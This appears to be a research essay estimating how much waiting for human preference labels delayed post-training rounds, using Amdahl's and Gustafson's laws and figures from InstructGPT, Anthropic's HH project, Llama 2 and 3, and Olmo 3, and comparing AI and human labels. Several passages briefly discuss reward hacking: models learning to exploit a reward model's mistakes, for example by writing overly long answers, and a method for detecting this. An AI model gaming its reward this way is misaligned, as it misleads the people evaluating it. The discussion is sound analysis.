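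Chip designers face a similar problem with AI tools that write circuit descriptions. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, distinguishes the time needed to produce a candidate design, to show that it is acceptable, and to build or test it physically. Shortening the first can "expose, rather than eliminate" the limits set by the others. Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, has reported speedups of up to 50 times for one part of the work, but Wang points out that this does not mean chips arrive 50 times sooner. The effect on the whole schedule depends on how much of it that part took up.

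### Amdahl's law

The standard way to calculate this comes from an argument about computers. Amdahl (1967) doubted that machines with many parallel processors would be as fast as their supporters hoped. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were housekeeping, which apparently had to run one after another. Amdahl thought a specialized machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Housekeeping alone would therefore limit the machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one, no matter how many processors shared the rest of the work.

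Amdahl's paper contained no equations. The formula that now carries his name came later:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + \dfrac{p}{s}}$$

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the part being improved, *s* is how many times faster that part becomes, and *S* is how many times faster the whole process becomes.

To derive it, call the original time 1. The unchanged part still takes 1 − *p*. The improved part used to take *p* and now takes *p*/*s*. Adding the two gives the new time, and dividing the old time by the new one gives *S*. As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks toward zero, so the speedup can approach a ceiling but never pass it:

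$$S_{\max} = \frac{1}{1-p}$$

If housekeeping falls to a fifth of the original total work and everything else becomes instant, the maximum speedup is 1/0.2, or 5, the bottom of Amdahl's range.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to people working with AI agents. Adding agents speeds up routine subtasks, but the parts that need fresh human thinking take as long as before. In post-training, deciding what counts as a good answer is probably one of those parts.

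### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A round consists of 3 weeks of labeling, 2.5 weeks of engineering, 1.5 weeks of training, 2 weeks of evaluation and 1 week of deciding what to do next.

If each step waits for the one before it, the round takes 10 weeks. Labeling takes 3 of those weeks, so *p* is 0.3. Instant labels would cut the round to 7 weeks, making it 1.43 times faster, which is the largest speedup any improvement in labeling can give. Labels that arrived twice as fast would cut it to 8.5 weeks, making it 1.18 times faster.

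Most teams would overlap the two steps, because engineers can do their part while annotators label. The steps then take 3 weeks instead of 5.5, and the round takes 7.5 weeks. Instant labels would cut the round only to 7 weeks, making it 1.07 times faster, because the 2.5 weeks of engineering remain.

AI feedback may also add work. Suppose the team spends a week of every round comparing the judge's choices with human ones and looking into the disagreements. If the same engineers do this checking, they can't do it alongside their other work. The sequential round then takes 8 weeks, which is still 1.25 times faster than with human labels. The overlapped round also takes 8 weeks, up from 7.5 with human labels, even though labeling has gone from three weeks to nothing.

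If one check covers four rounds, they take 29 weeks in total, an average of 7.25 weeks each. The table gives the average length of a round in weeks.

| | Human labels | Instant AI labels | Instant labels, with a check every round | Instant labels, with a check every four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step waits for the last | 10 | 7 | 8 | 7.25 |
| Labeling overlaps engineering | 7.5 | 7 | 8 | 7.25 |

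In general, AI feedback saves time only if the wait it removes from each round is longer than the time a check takes divided by the number of rounds the check covers. In the overlapped case the wait is half a week, so a one-week check has to cover more than two rounds.

Whether it can last that long depends on how much changes between rounds. Wang asks a similar question about chip design, how much earlier evidence a change makes obsolete, and calls it "revalidation locality." A one-line edit to a circuit can require engineers to retest nearly everything. In post-training, each new model gives somewhat different answers, and the reward models for Meta's chat characters lost much of their accuracy on answers collected less than a month later. A general-purpose judge may hold up better than a reward model trained on one product's conversations, but a team would need at least some spot checks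 to find out.

### Why *p* is the exposed wait

Even with instant labeling, the overlapped round would take at least 7 weeks, because engineering, training, evaluation and the decision take that long between them. Setting *p* to the share of the round that labelers spend working would therefore overstate the possible speedup. Labelers work for 3 of the 7.5 weeks, so *p* would be 0.4, the ceiling would be 1.67, and the round would shrink to 4.5 weeks.

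The calculation should use only the exposed wait, which is 0.5 of the 7.5 weeks. That makes *p* about 0.067 and the ceiling 1.07, as in the example. The same mistake would give a ceiling of 1.26 for the Atari experiments by Christiano and colleagues, where the five hours of labeling ran alongside a day of training.

The overlap also means that a small *s* is enough to remove the exposed wait. Annotators who worked 1.2 times as fast would finish in 2.5 weeks, at the same time as the engineers. A vendor that delivered half a week sooner would therefore help this team as much as an infinitely fast judge, and the team would have no judge to check. That a model can label thousands of times faster than a person is a poor guide to how much faster rounds became.

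Work that engineers do only to fill the wait for labels makes *p* look smaller than it is. If 1.5 of the 2.5 weeks of engineering were filler, the true *p* would be 0.27, and instant labels would cut the round from 7.5 weeks to 5.5, making it 1.36 times faster.

### When cheap labels change the work

The formula compares two ways of doing the same job. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) lists a fixed split between the two parts of the work as one of the formula's assumptions, and argues that these assumptions no longer fit modern computers. The best-known objection of this kind is much older.

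*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) describes three physics simulations run on a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work had to run in sequence, so Amdahl's formula would put the speedup at roughly 110 to 200 times. Gustafson and colleagues got speedups between 1,016 and 1,021 times.

They got there by making the simulations bigger. Gustafson argued that people who get a faster machine rarely run the same problem in less time. They run a more detailed one and let it take as long as before. If the running time stays fixed and the problem grows, the speedup is

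$$S_{\text{scaled}} = (1-q) + q\,s$$

where *q* is the share of time on the *new* system that goes to the part that became faster.

Suppose the sequential team keeps its 10-week round and runs an AI judge, 100 times faster than its annotators, for the full three weeks of labeling. Then *q* is 0.3 and the scaled speedup is 0.7 + 0.3 × 100 = 30.7. With human annotators, the same round would take 307 weeks, or almost six years.

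*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* (Shi, 1996) argued that the two laws are identical, and the example supports this. Labeling would take 300 of those 307 weeks, and putting *p* = 300/307 and *s* = 100 into Amdahl's formula also gives 30.7. The formulas differ only in whether they take the team's old round or its much larger current one as the standard.

No team would have ordered the 307-week round, though, so 30.7 measures how much labeling got done, not how much the model improved. When Stiennon and colleagues doubled their labels, the reward model's accuracy rose by only about 1.1%. A hundredfold increase is nearly seven doublings, so the gain would be about 7% even if every doubling added that much.

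Gustafson's objection is more convincing when a team uses fast labels to do work it would not have done otherwise. It can try three definitions of a good answer side by side, relabel its whole collection when a policy changes, or cover subjects for which it could never find annotators. A team that had to wait three weeks for each of these would have skipped most of them. The round might be no shorter, but the team would learn more from it, and measuring only the length of the round would not show that benefit.

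His objection applies less to a team that only wants more rounds. It assumes that the sequential part stays the same size as the problem grows, just as a program takes about as long to load for a large simulation as for a small one. Evaluating a finished model may well take the same two weeks whether the team trained it on fifty thousand labels or five million. But every additional round needs its own training, evaluation and decision, so instant labels would let the team run at most 1.43 times as many rounds a year, as Amdahl's formula predicts.

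### When more of one input makes up for another

Amdahl's law also leaves no room for substitution. A team with plenty of labels might get away with less of something else, such as trial-and-error experiments, because its reward model is better. Economists often describe this with a Cobb-Douglas function, which METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, used to model how much AI speeds up researchers. METR's version combines code with the other things researchers produce. With labels in place of code, it becomes

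$$Y = L^{\beta} R^{\,1-\beta}$$

where *Y* is the team's output, *L* is the quantity of labels, *R* is the quantity of everything else, and *β* is the share of time spent on labeling.

If *β* is 0.3, ten times as many labels raise output by a factor of 10<sup>0.3</sup>, or about 2. Amdahl's formula gives a factor of 1.37 when labels arrive ten times as fast. The Cobb-Douglas function also has no ceiling, so enough labels could in principle make up for any shortage elsewhere.

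More preference labels can't replace a training run or a safety test, so Amdahl's law describes such steps better. Labels could more plausibly replace some experiments, or some of the effort of choosing prompts carefully. The true gain from faster labels is probably between the two estimates, and closer to Amdahl's where the later steps are required.

Even when inputs can substitute for one another, speeding up one of them speeds up the whole by much less. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used a model of this kind to estimate that researchers might have to work about ten times faster to double a laboratory's overall progress, partly because they also need computing power to test their ideas.

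### When one step affects another

The worked example treats the steps as independent, but people often compare answers again during evaluation at the end of a round, so a good judge might shorten that step too. If one of the two weeks of evaluation is spent waiting for human comparisons, and the judge removes that wait as well as the wait for training labels, the sequential round falls from 10 weeks to 6 and the overlapped round from 7.5 to 6. The overlapped team's gain is then 1.25 instead of 1.07.

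Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes a related point about a factory that wants to raise its productivity. Engineers have to find, build and test each improvement, usually several times over, and hiring more of them does not remove the need to work in sequence. An accurate simulator of the production line could remove it by letting them run tests in parallel. A judge that reliably predicted what people prefer would help a post-training team in a similar way.

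A judge used in both training and evaluation may make the same mistakes in both. If a model learns to write long answers because the judge overrates them, the same judge will give it high marks in the evaluation. Adding other judges may not solve this. Wang warns that AI agents that check hardware may share training data and mistaken assumptions, so repeating a flawed check with several of them does not add confidence as independent trials would.

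Cheap labels can also make evaluation longer, because a team that can train five versions of a model instead of one has five to evaluate. Wang describes how AI agents can produce more circuit variants than engineers and their tools can inspect, so that candidates increase while accepted changes decrease. In the overlapped round, an extra half week of evaluation would cancel the whole benefit of instant labels. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its researchers now contribute code faster and run more experiments, but it expects overall progress to lag behind those figures because research has "many potential bottlenecks".

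Worse labels could add even more time than extra evaluation, because a bad round may have to start again. Suppose AI feedback spoils a fraction *f* of rounds that human labels would not have spoiled. The overlapped team then averages 7/(1 − *f*) weeks per successful round, which reaches the old 7.5 weeks when *f* is 1/15. The sequential team could tolerate three spoiled rounds in ten. In both cases the break-even fraction equals *p*, so the less a team waited for human labels, the fewer rounds it can lose to an AI judge's mistakes before the time saved is gone.

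### When the other steps get faster too

The formula assumes that the rest of the round takes as long as before, but the rest could speed up too, which would weaken the third view. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* used the law to criticize *AI 2027*, a forecast of extremely rapid AI progress. The post listed many research activities besides experiments, including data collection, evaluation and safety testing, and argued that some would be harder to automate and would hold back the rest. It also noted that the law often starts to matter at speedups as small as twofold. In the comments, the author conceded that this argument rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the forecast's milestones, which assumed AI systems able to do nearly everything a researcher does. If every activity speeds up, no slow activity remains to limit the overall speedup.

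Uneven progress can even bring back an old delay. Suppose coding agents cut the engineering in the overlapped round from 2.5 weeks to half a week, while annotators still need three. The round still takes 7.5 weeks, but the wait for labels after the engineering is done has grown from half a week to 2.5 weeks. Instant labels would now cut the round to 5 weeks, making it 1.5 times faster. Human labels that rarely delayed anyone in 2022 could therefore delay a team today, simply because its engineers finish sooner.

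### Three questions that divide the views

The arithmetic can't say which of the three views is right, because each view depends on different facts about real teams.

People who think labels held teams back expect the exposed wait to have been a large part of the round, especially if they count work that teams did only to fill the time. Others think teams rarely waited. If they are right and the exposed wait was close to zero, even a perfect judge would have made little difference to speed. The best evidence is the calendars of real projects.

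AI feedback can remove the wait for human labels only if it is good enough, and it may be good enough for some kinds of judgment but not others. Where it isn't, a team either keeps waiting for people or has to check the AI's labels and loses some training rounds to bad ones.

The third view can be right only if another step takes nearly as long as labeling did and doesn't get shorter when labeling does. Training, engineering and evaluation are all candidates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes one delay that faster labels would not obviously reduce: researchers need a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm made the model better. But a team may also choose to use the saved time for larger or more varied rounds, in which case it could have benefited from faster labels even if its schedule stayed the same.

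## How much of the calendar went to labels in published projects

Meta trained five RLHF versions of Llama 2 during 14 weeks of human labeling, or about one every 20 days. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, later spent 21 days on a single reinforcement learning run for its reasoning model Olmo 3.1, which used verifiable rewards instead of preference labels. A long gap between versions is therefore poor evidence that a team was waiting for labels.

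The exposed wait in a round is the time from the day everything else the team needed for training was ready to the day the labels were ready. No laboratory has published a timestamped log of a round, so both dates are missing for every project, which is the main weakness of any estimate. Developers have published label counts, delivery schedules and some training times, which are enough to set a range. The lower bound is always zero, because the team may have had other work to do until the last label arrived. The upper bound is the length of the whole round minus known training time. It is certainly too high, because it counts engineering, experiments and evaluation as waiting.

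### InstructGPT's long labeling effort

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank answers to 51,094 prompts. They used 33,207 of these prompts to train the reward model and the rest to check it. The labelers also scored each answer from 1 to 7 and answered a list of yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice.

At an assumed 10 to 20 minutes per prompt, the rankings would have taken 8,500 to 17,000 hours, or about five to eleven weeks for forty contractors working full time. This estimate is inferred from the size of the dataset, and the true figure could be higher because the same team also wrote example answers and judged the finished models.

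Training the final model probably took much less time. Ouyang and colleagues report the computation used in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second sustained for a day. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and reinforcement learning took 60. On a cluster that sustained 10 petaflop/s, which is again an assumption, the two steps would have taken about half a day and six days.

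Labeling may therefore have taken six to eleven times as long as the final training, the reverse of the Atari experiments. But the team must have started reinforcement learning before labeling ended, because some of the comparisons covered answers from models that had already been through it. Most of the comparisons did not require a new reinforcement learning model.

About 80% of the reward model's training prompts came from customers trying out earlier InstructGPT models. OpenAI had to build a model, put it online and let people use it before anyone could rank answers to those prompts, and faster labeling would not have shortened that wait.

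### Anthropic's weekly cycle

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a much tighter schedule in the Anthropic project that preceded *Constitutional AI*. For about five weeks, the researchers updated their reward models and assistants roughly once a week. Crowdworkers chatted with the newest assistants and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn, and the researchers used these choices in the next update. The crowdworkers made 22,000 comparisons in all, or about 4,400 a week.

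While the new comparisons came in, the researchers ran most of the paper's experiments on 140,000 comparisons they already had from earlier models. Waiting for labels may therefore have added almost no time to the project as a whole.

Labeling could have taken up much of the weekly cycle. If training and setting up the new assistants took two days, instant labels could have cut the cycle from seven days to two, but if they took five days, it could only have fallen to five. The two-day and five-day figures are hypothetical, though training probably fit within about a week, given the weekly schedule.

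The number of labels may also explain why the cycle lasted a week. The team already had 96,000 helpfulness comparisons, so a week of crowdwork added less than 5%. A daily update would have added less than 1%, which would hardly have justified retraining everything. This is an inference, but it makes this project the best evidence among those published that labeling limited how fast the work went.

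Fresh data seemed to help. Bai and colleagues trained one assistant on about 44,000 comparisons from the earliest models and another on the same number, split evenly among the earliest models, an intermediate group and the weekly updates. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second. However, only a third of its data came from the weekly updates, so the experiment does not show that weekly updates were better than monthly ones.

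Labelers sometimes had to wait for the models. The intermediate models typically generated 16 replies and used a reward model to pick which to show. Crowdworkers reported that these models were slower, and Anthropic raised their pay to compensate. When people label live conversations, slow generation delays the labeling, so part of what looks like annotation time is spent generating answers.

The team also found a faster way to detect when an assistant had started to exploit mistakes in its reward model. The rigorous test was to have crowdworkers compare versions from different points in training, but Bai and colleagues noted that collecting this feedback "can be slow and expensive". So they also split their existing comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained assistants against one model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed closely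 until about 150,000 training samples and then diverged. The researchers warned that the two reward models might share the same mistakes, which makes this test weaker than crowdworker comparisons.

### Fourteen weekly batches for Llama 2

Meta's annotators also worked in weekly batches but on a far larger scale, producing 1,418,091 comparisons for *Llama 2* in 14 batches. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356. Only 20% of the total arrived in the first seven weeks.

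Meta attributes the growth to new annotators joining and to all of them getting faster with practice. They sped up even though the average example nearly doubled in length. At the final week's pace, they would have finished all 1.4 million comparisons in less than six weeks.

So labels were much scarcer early in the project than late in it, and some of that shortage came from building a workforce, which only had to be done once. Having the full workforce from the start would not necessarily have saved eight weeks, because Meta wanted labels on the answers of each new version. To use the labels in the same way, it would have had to train a version about every eight days.

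Reinforcement learning could have kept up with that schedule. A run on the largest model took 200 to 400 steps averaging 330 seconds each, or 18 to 37 hours in total. Meta added reinforcement learning only near the end, and relied on rejection sampling before that. Its engineers also had to fix a problem that made the model generate answers about 20 times more slowly during training, and such work can fill the time between deliveries.

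Meta says it collected the labels "in parallel with model enhancements", so some of the labeling overlapped with model development. But it also wanted fresh labels before each round of tuning, which would mean waiting for at least one weekly batch per version. Versions took 2.8 weeks on average, so that batch would have taken up at most about a third of the round.

Annotation also served partly as evaluation. Meta included answers from both the new model and the previous one in the next batch, so the annotators' choices showed whether the new one was better. Replacing the annotators would have removed that check as well. By 2023, though, the team was already using reward model scores to choose among experimental models within a round, partly to iterate faster than it could by waiting for people. People later evaluated the major versions.

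As the models improved, annotators found the pairs of answers harder to tell apart. In a growing share of comparisons, they marked one answer as only negligibly better or said they were unsure. Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted their choices 80.7% of the time when one answer was significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time in these close cases. Similarly, Anthropic's final reward model scored 74% on comparisons from the earliest models and 67% on those from the weekly updates. Each label in a late batch probably improved the reward model less than one in an early batch, so later rounds may have needed more labels for the same benefit.

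### Llama 3 and late labels

Meta also collected new preference labels in each of Llama 3's six rounds, but it organized the work so that staff could more easily avoid waiting. In a 2024 post on the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert quotes a member of the post-training team as saying that staff "could async explore many different workstreams". Separate groups worked on subjects such as coding and mathematics, and all fed their data into the same simple training loop.

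Under this arrangement, a late batch of labels does not have to delay a round, because the team can train on whatever the other groups have finished and use the labels in the next round. If Meta worked that way, slow labels would have reduced what a round achieved without making it longer. But the team member was explaining why Meta had chosen such a simple loop, so the remark is only indirect evidence about whether rounds waited for labels.

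### Rounds with almost no wait for people

Three later projects largely did without new human comparisons, so they give an idea of how long the rest of a round takes. The most detailed figures come from Olmo 3 Think, Ai2's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Lambert quotes the developers' own account of the final round, which had three training stages:

- Supervised fine-tuning took 36 hours, with four learning rates running in parallel on 256 graphics chips each. Evaluating, merging and confirming the resulting models took about 12 more, for a total of two days.
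- Preference tuning with DPO needed about 18 hours for a full set of learning rates, but problems with the computing cluster stretched it over several days.
- Reinforcement learning took about five days, of which the team lost at least one to similar problems.

If the cluster had worked perfectly, the three stages would have taken at most 162 hours, or just under a week. Lambert says they actually took a couple of weeks, so roughly half of that time seems to have gone to unstable machines, gaps between stages and other work. A team can apparently lose a week of a two-week round for reasons that don't involve annotators.

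Evaluation took up most of the last 12 of the 48 hours in the first stage. The developers say it used a larger share of their computing in post-training because reasoning models write such long answers.

After releasing Olmo 3, Ai2 continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips, which produced Olmo 3.1 and brought the whole effort to about five weeks. The team already had a finished model and chose to keep training to get a better one. The length of a round is therefore hard to interpret, because teams that no longer have to wait for something may decide to train longer.

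These figures describe only the final model. Lambert estimates that working out the recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times as much computing as the last few runs. Developing Tülu 3, an earlier open recipe, took thousands of experiments and evaluations on small models. Many such experiments can run at once, so the wait doesn't grow in proportion to the computing. But a team that uses human labels can do much of this work with labels it already has, as Anthropic did, so the wait for new labels is likely to be a smaller share of the whole project than of its final round.

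DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its developers used verifiable rewards for the reasoning stage, so waiting for preference labels added no time to that stage.

### Did deliveries create the rounds?

This section has so far treated the number of rounds as fixed, but it may have depended on labeling. In the Interconnects post, Lambert suggests that running several rounds of preference training was "likely mostly a practicality", because annotation companies deliver their data in batches and because small training runs reduce risk by letting a team see whether it is on track before all the data has arrived. In a 2023 post about *Llama 2*, Lambert also writes that batches let the annotation company and the customer check that labeling is going well, and give the customer time to adjust the prompts and answers.

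How much time instant labels would have saved depends on why teams ran several rounds. If they did so only because labels came in installments, instant labels would have let them train once and finish, which could have saved much more time than the exposed wait in any one round. If they did so to catch mistakes early, they would still have run several rounds with instant labels.

Meta received 14 batches of human preference data for Llama 2 but trained only five versions, which suggests that deliveries did not set the number of training rounds. Nemotron 340B, a 2024 model from NVIDIA, is better evidence. According to Lambert, NVIDIA used a large amount of synthetic data in place of human preference data but still ran four rounds of preference training, compared with five for Llama 2 and six for Llama 3.

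Reducing risk was useful. Meta had trained each version of Llama 2 only on answers sampled from the one before, and noticed that the third version had become worse at writing rhyming poems. Including the best answers from all earlier versions fixed the problem. With a single long run, the team might have discovered the fault only at the end.

Teams also had a technical reason to train in several rounds, since reward models become less accurate as the language model changes. Lambert's point about deliveries explains why teams started training before they had all their labels, but it is a weaker explanation for why they trained so many times.

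### What the limits allow

The table brings the projects together. An asterisk marks an inference, and a dash means that there is no estimate.

| Project | New human comparisons | Time to collect them | Work done meanwhile | Training time | Exposed wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Rankings for 51,094 prompts | 5–11 weeks* | Some reinforcement learning* | About a week for the final model* | 0–11 weeks in total* |
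| Anthropic's assistant | 22,000 in the weekly phase | About 5 weeks | Experiments on 140,000 earlier comparisons | Under a week per cycle* | 0 to almost 7 days per cycle* |
| Llama 2 | 1,418,091 | 14 weeks | Model development | 18–37 hours for a reinforcement learning run* | 0–19 days per version* |
| Llama 3 | New labels in all six rounds | — | Separate work on coding, mathematics and other subjects | — | 0 or more* |
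| Tülu 3 | Few or none | — | Thousands of small experiments and evaluations | — | About 0* |
| Olmo 3 | Few or none | — | — | About 2 weeks, including evaluation and lost time | About 0* |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None for the reasoning stage | — | — | — | 0 in the reasoning stage* |

Amdahl's formula, with *p* as the exposed wait's share of the round, converts these limits into maximum speedups. At the low end of every range, there is no speedup. At the high end, InstructGPT would have had a *p* of 0.92 and a maximum speedup of about 12, and Llama 2 would have had a *p* of 0.96 and a maximum of about 26.

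The high figures are not believable. For Llama 2, they would mean that an average round consisted only of 19 days of waiting for labels and 18 hours of training. But Meta also had to train reward models, generate and score answers, compare experimental versions and decide what to change.

More realistic assumptions give much smaller gains. If each version of Llama 2 waited a full week for one batch of labels, instant labels would have cut the average round from 2.8 weeks to 1.8, a speedup of 1.56 times. Olmo 3 needed two weeks with almost no wait for labels. If the rest of a Llama 2 round took equally long, labels added 0.8 weeks and the maximum speedup was 1.4 times.

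The two estimates are close, but both are rough. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning took five days, whereas Llama 2's took a day and a half at most, so the rest of a Llama 2 round may have taken less than two weeks. In that case, labeling could have delayed Meta by more than the second estimate. But Meta was improving its models while the labels came in, and if that work took as long as the labeling, the labeling caused no delay.

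The maximum speedup for Anthropic's weekly cycle depends almost entirely on how long training took. It is 3.5 times if training took two days and 1.4 times if it took five. Even the larger figure applies only to a five-week phase of the project, during which the researchers had other experiments to run.

The labeling time for InstructGPT is the hardest to narrow down, because OpenAI was building much of its dataset from scratch. A team doing that cannot train a good reward model until it has a reasonable number of labels, so the wait for the first reward model may well have been long. Later rounds can start from existing labels, so a wait of several weeks is more plausible for a laboratory's first project than for its third or fourth.

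### The time labeling took from researchers

Labeling can also slow a team even when it is never idle, because it takes up researchers' time. Bai and colleagues were in daily contact with their main group of about 30 crowdworkers, announcing new tasks and discussing difficult cases. Ouyang and colleagues trained their labelers, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a chat room. In the 2023 post on *Llama 2*, Lambert guessed that this kind of RLHF needed a team of at least six to ten people, partly because it involved contracts and close contact with outside companies.

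Suppose one member of an eight-person team does nothing but manage labeling. Even if the other seven could divide the rest of the team's work perfectly, it would take them 8/7 as long as it would take all eight, or about 14% longer. The round would therefore be slower than it would be without human labels, even if the exposed wait were zero. Switching to an AI judge would recover only part of that time, because someone has to maintain the judge too.

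### The same wait in a longer round

Olmo 3 also shows how much a wait for labels would matter in a more recent project. Suppose its developers had needed a week of human labeling during which they could do nothing else. The two-week round would have taken three weeks, and instant labels would have made it 1.5 times as fast. With the additional 21 days of reinforcement learning, the same week would have lengthened the round from five weeks to six, and instant labels would have made it only 1.2 times as fast. As developers spend longer on reinforcement learning with automatic checks, the same wait for preference labels becomes a smaller part of the round, even if annotators work no faster.

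## What changed in speed and quality when AI feedback replaced human labels

An AI judge can label in hours what might take annotators days or weeks, but this removes a delay only if the labels are good enough to train on. AI labels have often worked about as well as human ones on short summaries and ordinary chat. There is much less evidence on speed, because the main studies compared the quality and price of the labels and did not time the same round with each kind. The best evidence on speed therefore comes from a simulator built for research experiments.

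### How a model labels a pair

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the published version of their Google study, describe the procedure in detail. Their judge was PaLM 2 Large, a general-purpose model with no special training in judging. To label two summaries of a Reddit post, they took these steps:

1. They gave the judge the post, the two summaries (numbered 1 and 2) and instructions that defined a good summary by its coherence, accuracy and coverage.
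2. The judge wrote a short explanation of which summary was better.
3. They added the explanation to the prompt and asked for the preferred summary. They then read off the probabilities the judge gave to "1" and "2" as its next word, and rescaled them to add up to 1.
4. They repeated the process with the summaries in the opposite order and averaged the two results.

AI judges tend to favor a summary because of its position, so each pair was judged twice, with the order reversed the second time. PaLM 2 Large picked the same position both times for 18% of pairs, nearly always the summary it saw first. The smallest PaLM 2 model picked the same position both times for 56% of pairs.

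Suppose the judge gives summary A a probability of 0.70 when A comes first and 0.54 when it comes second. The label is then 0.62 for A and 0.38 for B. If the reward model predicts that A wins with probability *P*, its penalty is

$$-\left[0.62 \ln P + 0.38 \ln (1-P)\right]$$

The penalty is lowest when *P* is 0.62, which in the Bradley-Terry formula means a score gap of ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49. A single human label that names A would keep pushing the scores further apart. AI labels can therefore train the reward model to give close pairs similar scores, which a single choice by one annotator can't.

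### Results on summaries and chat

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues replaced human harmlessness labels with about ten written principles. They first had an assistant criticize and rewrite its own harmful answers, and fine-tuned a model on the rewritten versions. They then trained it further with AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. Crowdworkers who compared models in open-ended conversations found the new ones less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels for both qualities.

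This comparison changed more than the source of the labels. The new models had also gone through the rewriting step, and the older human labels favored evasive answers, which crowdworkers following new instructions now marked down when two answers were equally harmless. The result shows that the whole method worked, but human labels collected under those instructions might have worked just as well.

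Lee and colleagues compared human and AI labels directly by training one reward model on each, using existing collections of answer pairs. They then used each reward model to train a small PaLM 2 model, and people evaluated the results.

| Human evaluation | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to those of the starting model | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful chat answers preferred to those of the starting model | 64% | 63% |
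| Chat answers rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

The starting model, which had only supervised fine-tuning, scored 64% on harmlessness. In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred the model trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful chat, so neither kind of label had a clear advantage. Both models wrote longer summaries than the starting model, which may have helped them. Adjusting for length reduced their win rates against it to 61% and 59%, but the gap between them stayed the same.

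Reward models trained on AI labels predicted 74.2% of human choices between summaries, compared with 79.3% for those trained on human labels. The gap was wider for helpful chat, at 67.8% compared with 76.0%. The finished models were still equally good, so a reward model may be good enough even if it fairly often fails to predict what people choose.

Small changes to the judge's prompt can affect the trained model, though. Lee and colleagues compared two prompts. The judge agreed with human labels on 76.1% of pairs with the first and 78.0% with the second. People preferred summaries from the model trained with the second prompt 59% of the time, even though its reward model was less accurate. The researchers warn against drawing general conclusions from one comparison, but it suggests that a team may have to train a model and show people its answers to find out which prompt is better.

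The tasks were fairly easy, and each model went through one round of training. The study doesn't show whether AI labels would keep working through six rounds, as Meta's human labels did for Llama 3.

Lee and colleagues also tested a method that could save more time. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, so the team did not need to label pairs or train a reward model. Because the judge scored the newest answers, its scores could not go out of date as old labels do. People preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time, compared with 68% when the same small judge had labeled pairs for a reward model. For helpful chat, the judge was the same model that training started from, and the trained version still beat it 66% of the time.

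The shortcut uses more computing during training because the judge has to read every answer. To limit this, the researchers used the smallest PaLM 2 model as the judge. A team with plenty of annotators and few chips might not save any time this way.

### Where AI labels fell short

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) got a worse result from AI labels alone. They used GPT-4o to label Reddit summaries and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They then tried to find the labels most likely to be wrong, so that people would have to check only those.

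The method starts by training a reward model on GPT-4o's labels and sorting the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label. Labels it strongly agrees with are probably right, and the system reverses those it disagrees with very strongly. People label the doubtful pairs in between, starting with the strongest disagreements. The system then trains a new reward model, giving the human labels extra weight and leaving out many of the remaining doubtful pairs, and repeats the process.

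The reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels on 6% of HH-RLHF, and from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels on 7% of the Reddit summaries. Xu and colleagues then used DPO to train models on the resulting labels. The table shows the percentage of each model's answers that beat those of a model without preference training.

| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
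|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on selected pairs | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| Human only | 55.7 | 60.2 |

Xu and colleagues found that on HH-RLHF, training on GPT-4o's labels alone was no better than skipping preference training. Lee and colleagues had got a 63% win rate on Anthropic's helpfulness data using labels from an older model. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, which Xu and colleagues deliberately did not fine-tune, or from their use of DPO instead of reinforcement learning. They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than people, pick the winning answers. Human labels did worse in their study than in Lee and colleagues', so the AI labels can't explain the whole gap.

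The selected pairs did better than a full set of human labels, which Xu and colleagues attribute to leaving out noisy and biased examples. Their explanation is plausible, but an AI judge produced the scores, so I put more weight on the failure of the GPT-4o labels than on this small lead over human ones.

A team that needs only 6% of the labels can still wait weeks for them if each batch is slow to start. Suppose annotators need a week to get started on any batch, and labeling every pair would take two more weeks. Labeling everything in one batch then takes three weeks. Labeling 6% of the pairs takes less than a day of work, but splitting that work into two consecutive batches brings the total to just over two weeks. With five batches, the total is more than five weeks, which is longer than labeling everything would have taken.

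Xu and colleagues used human labels from existing datasets, so they did not have to wait for annotators. They recommend splitting the labeling into only about two batches, because each batch requires more computing and another wait for annotators. The method would save the most time for a team with annotators already on call.

In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) chose the pairs differently, by training a model to predict how well a reward model would perform with any given mix of human and AI labels. They then picked the mix with the best predicted performance. They developed the method on 10,000 pairs that had both kinds of label. They found that the chosen mix produced better reward models than human or AI labels alone, and the method also worked on three other datasets. Human labels were useful, for example, on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns.

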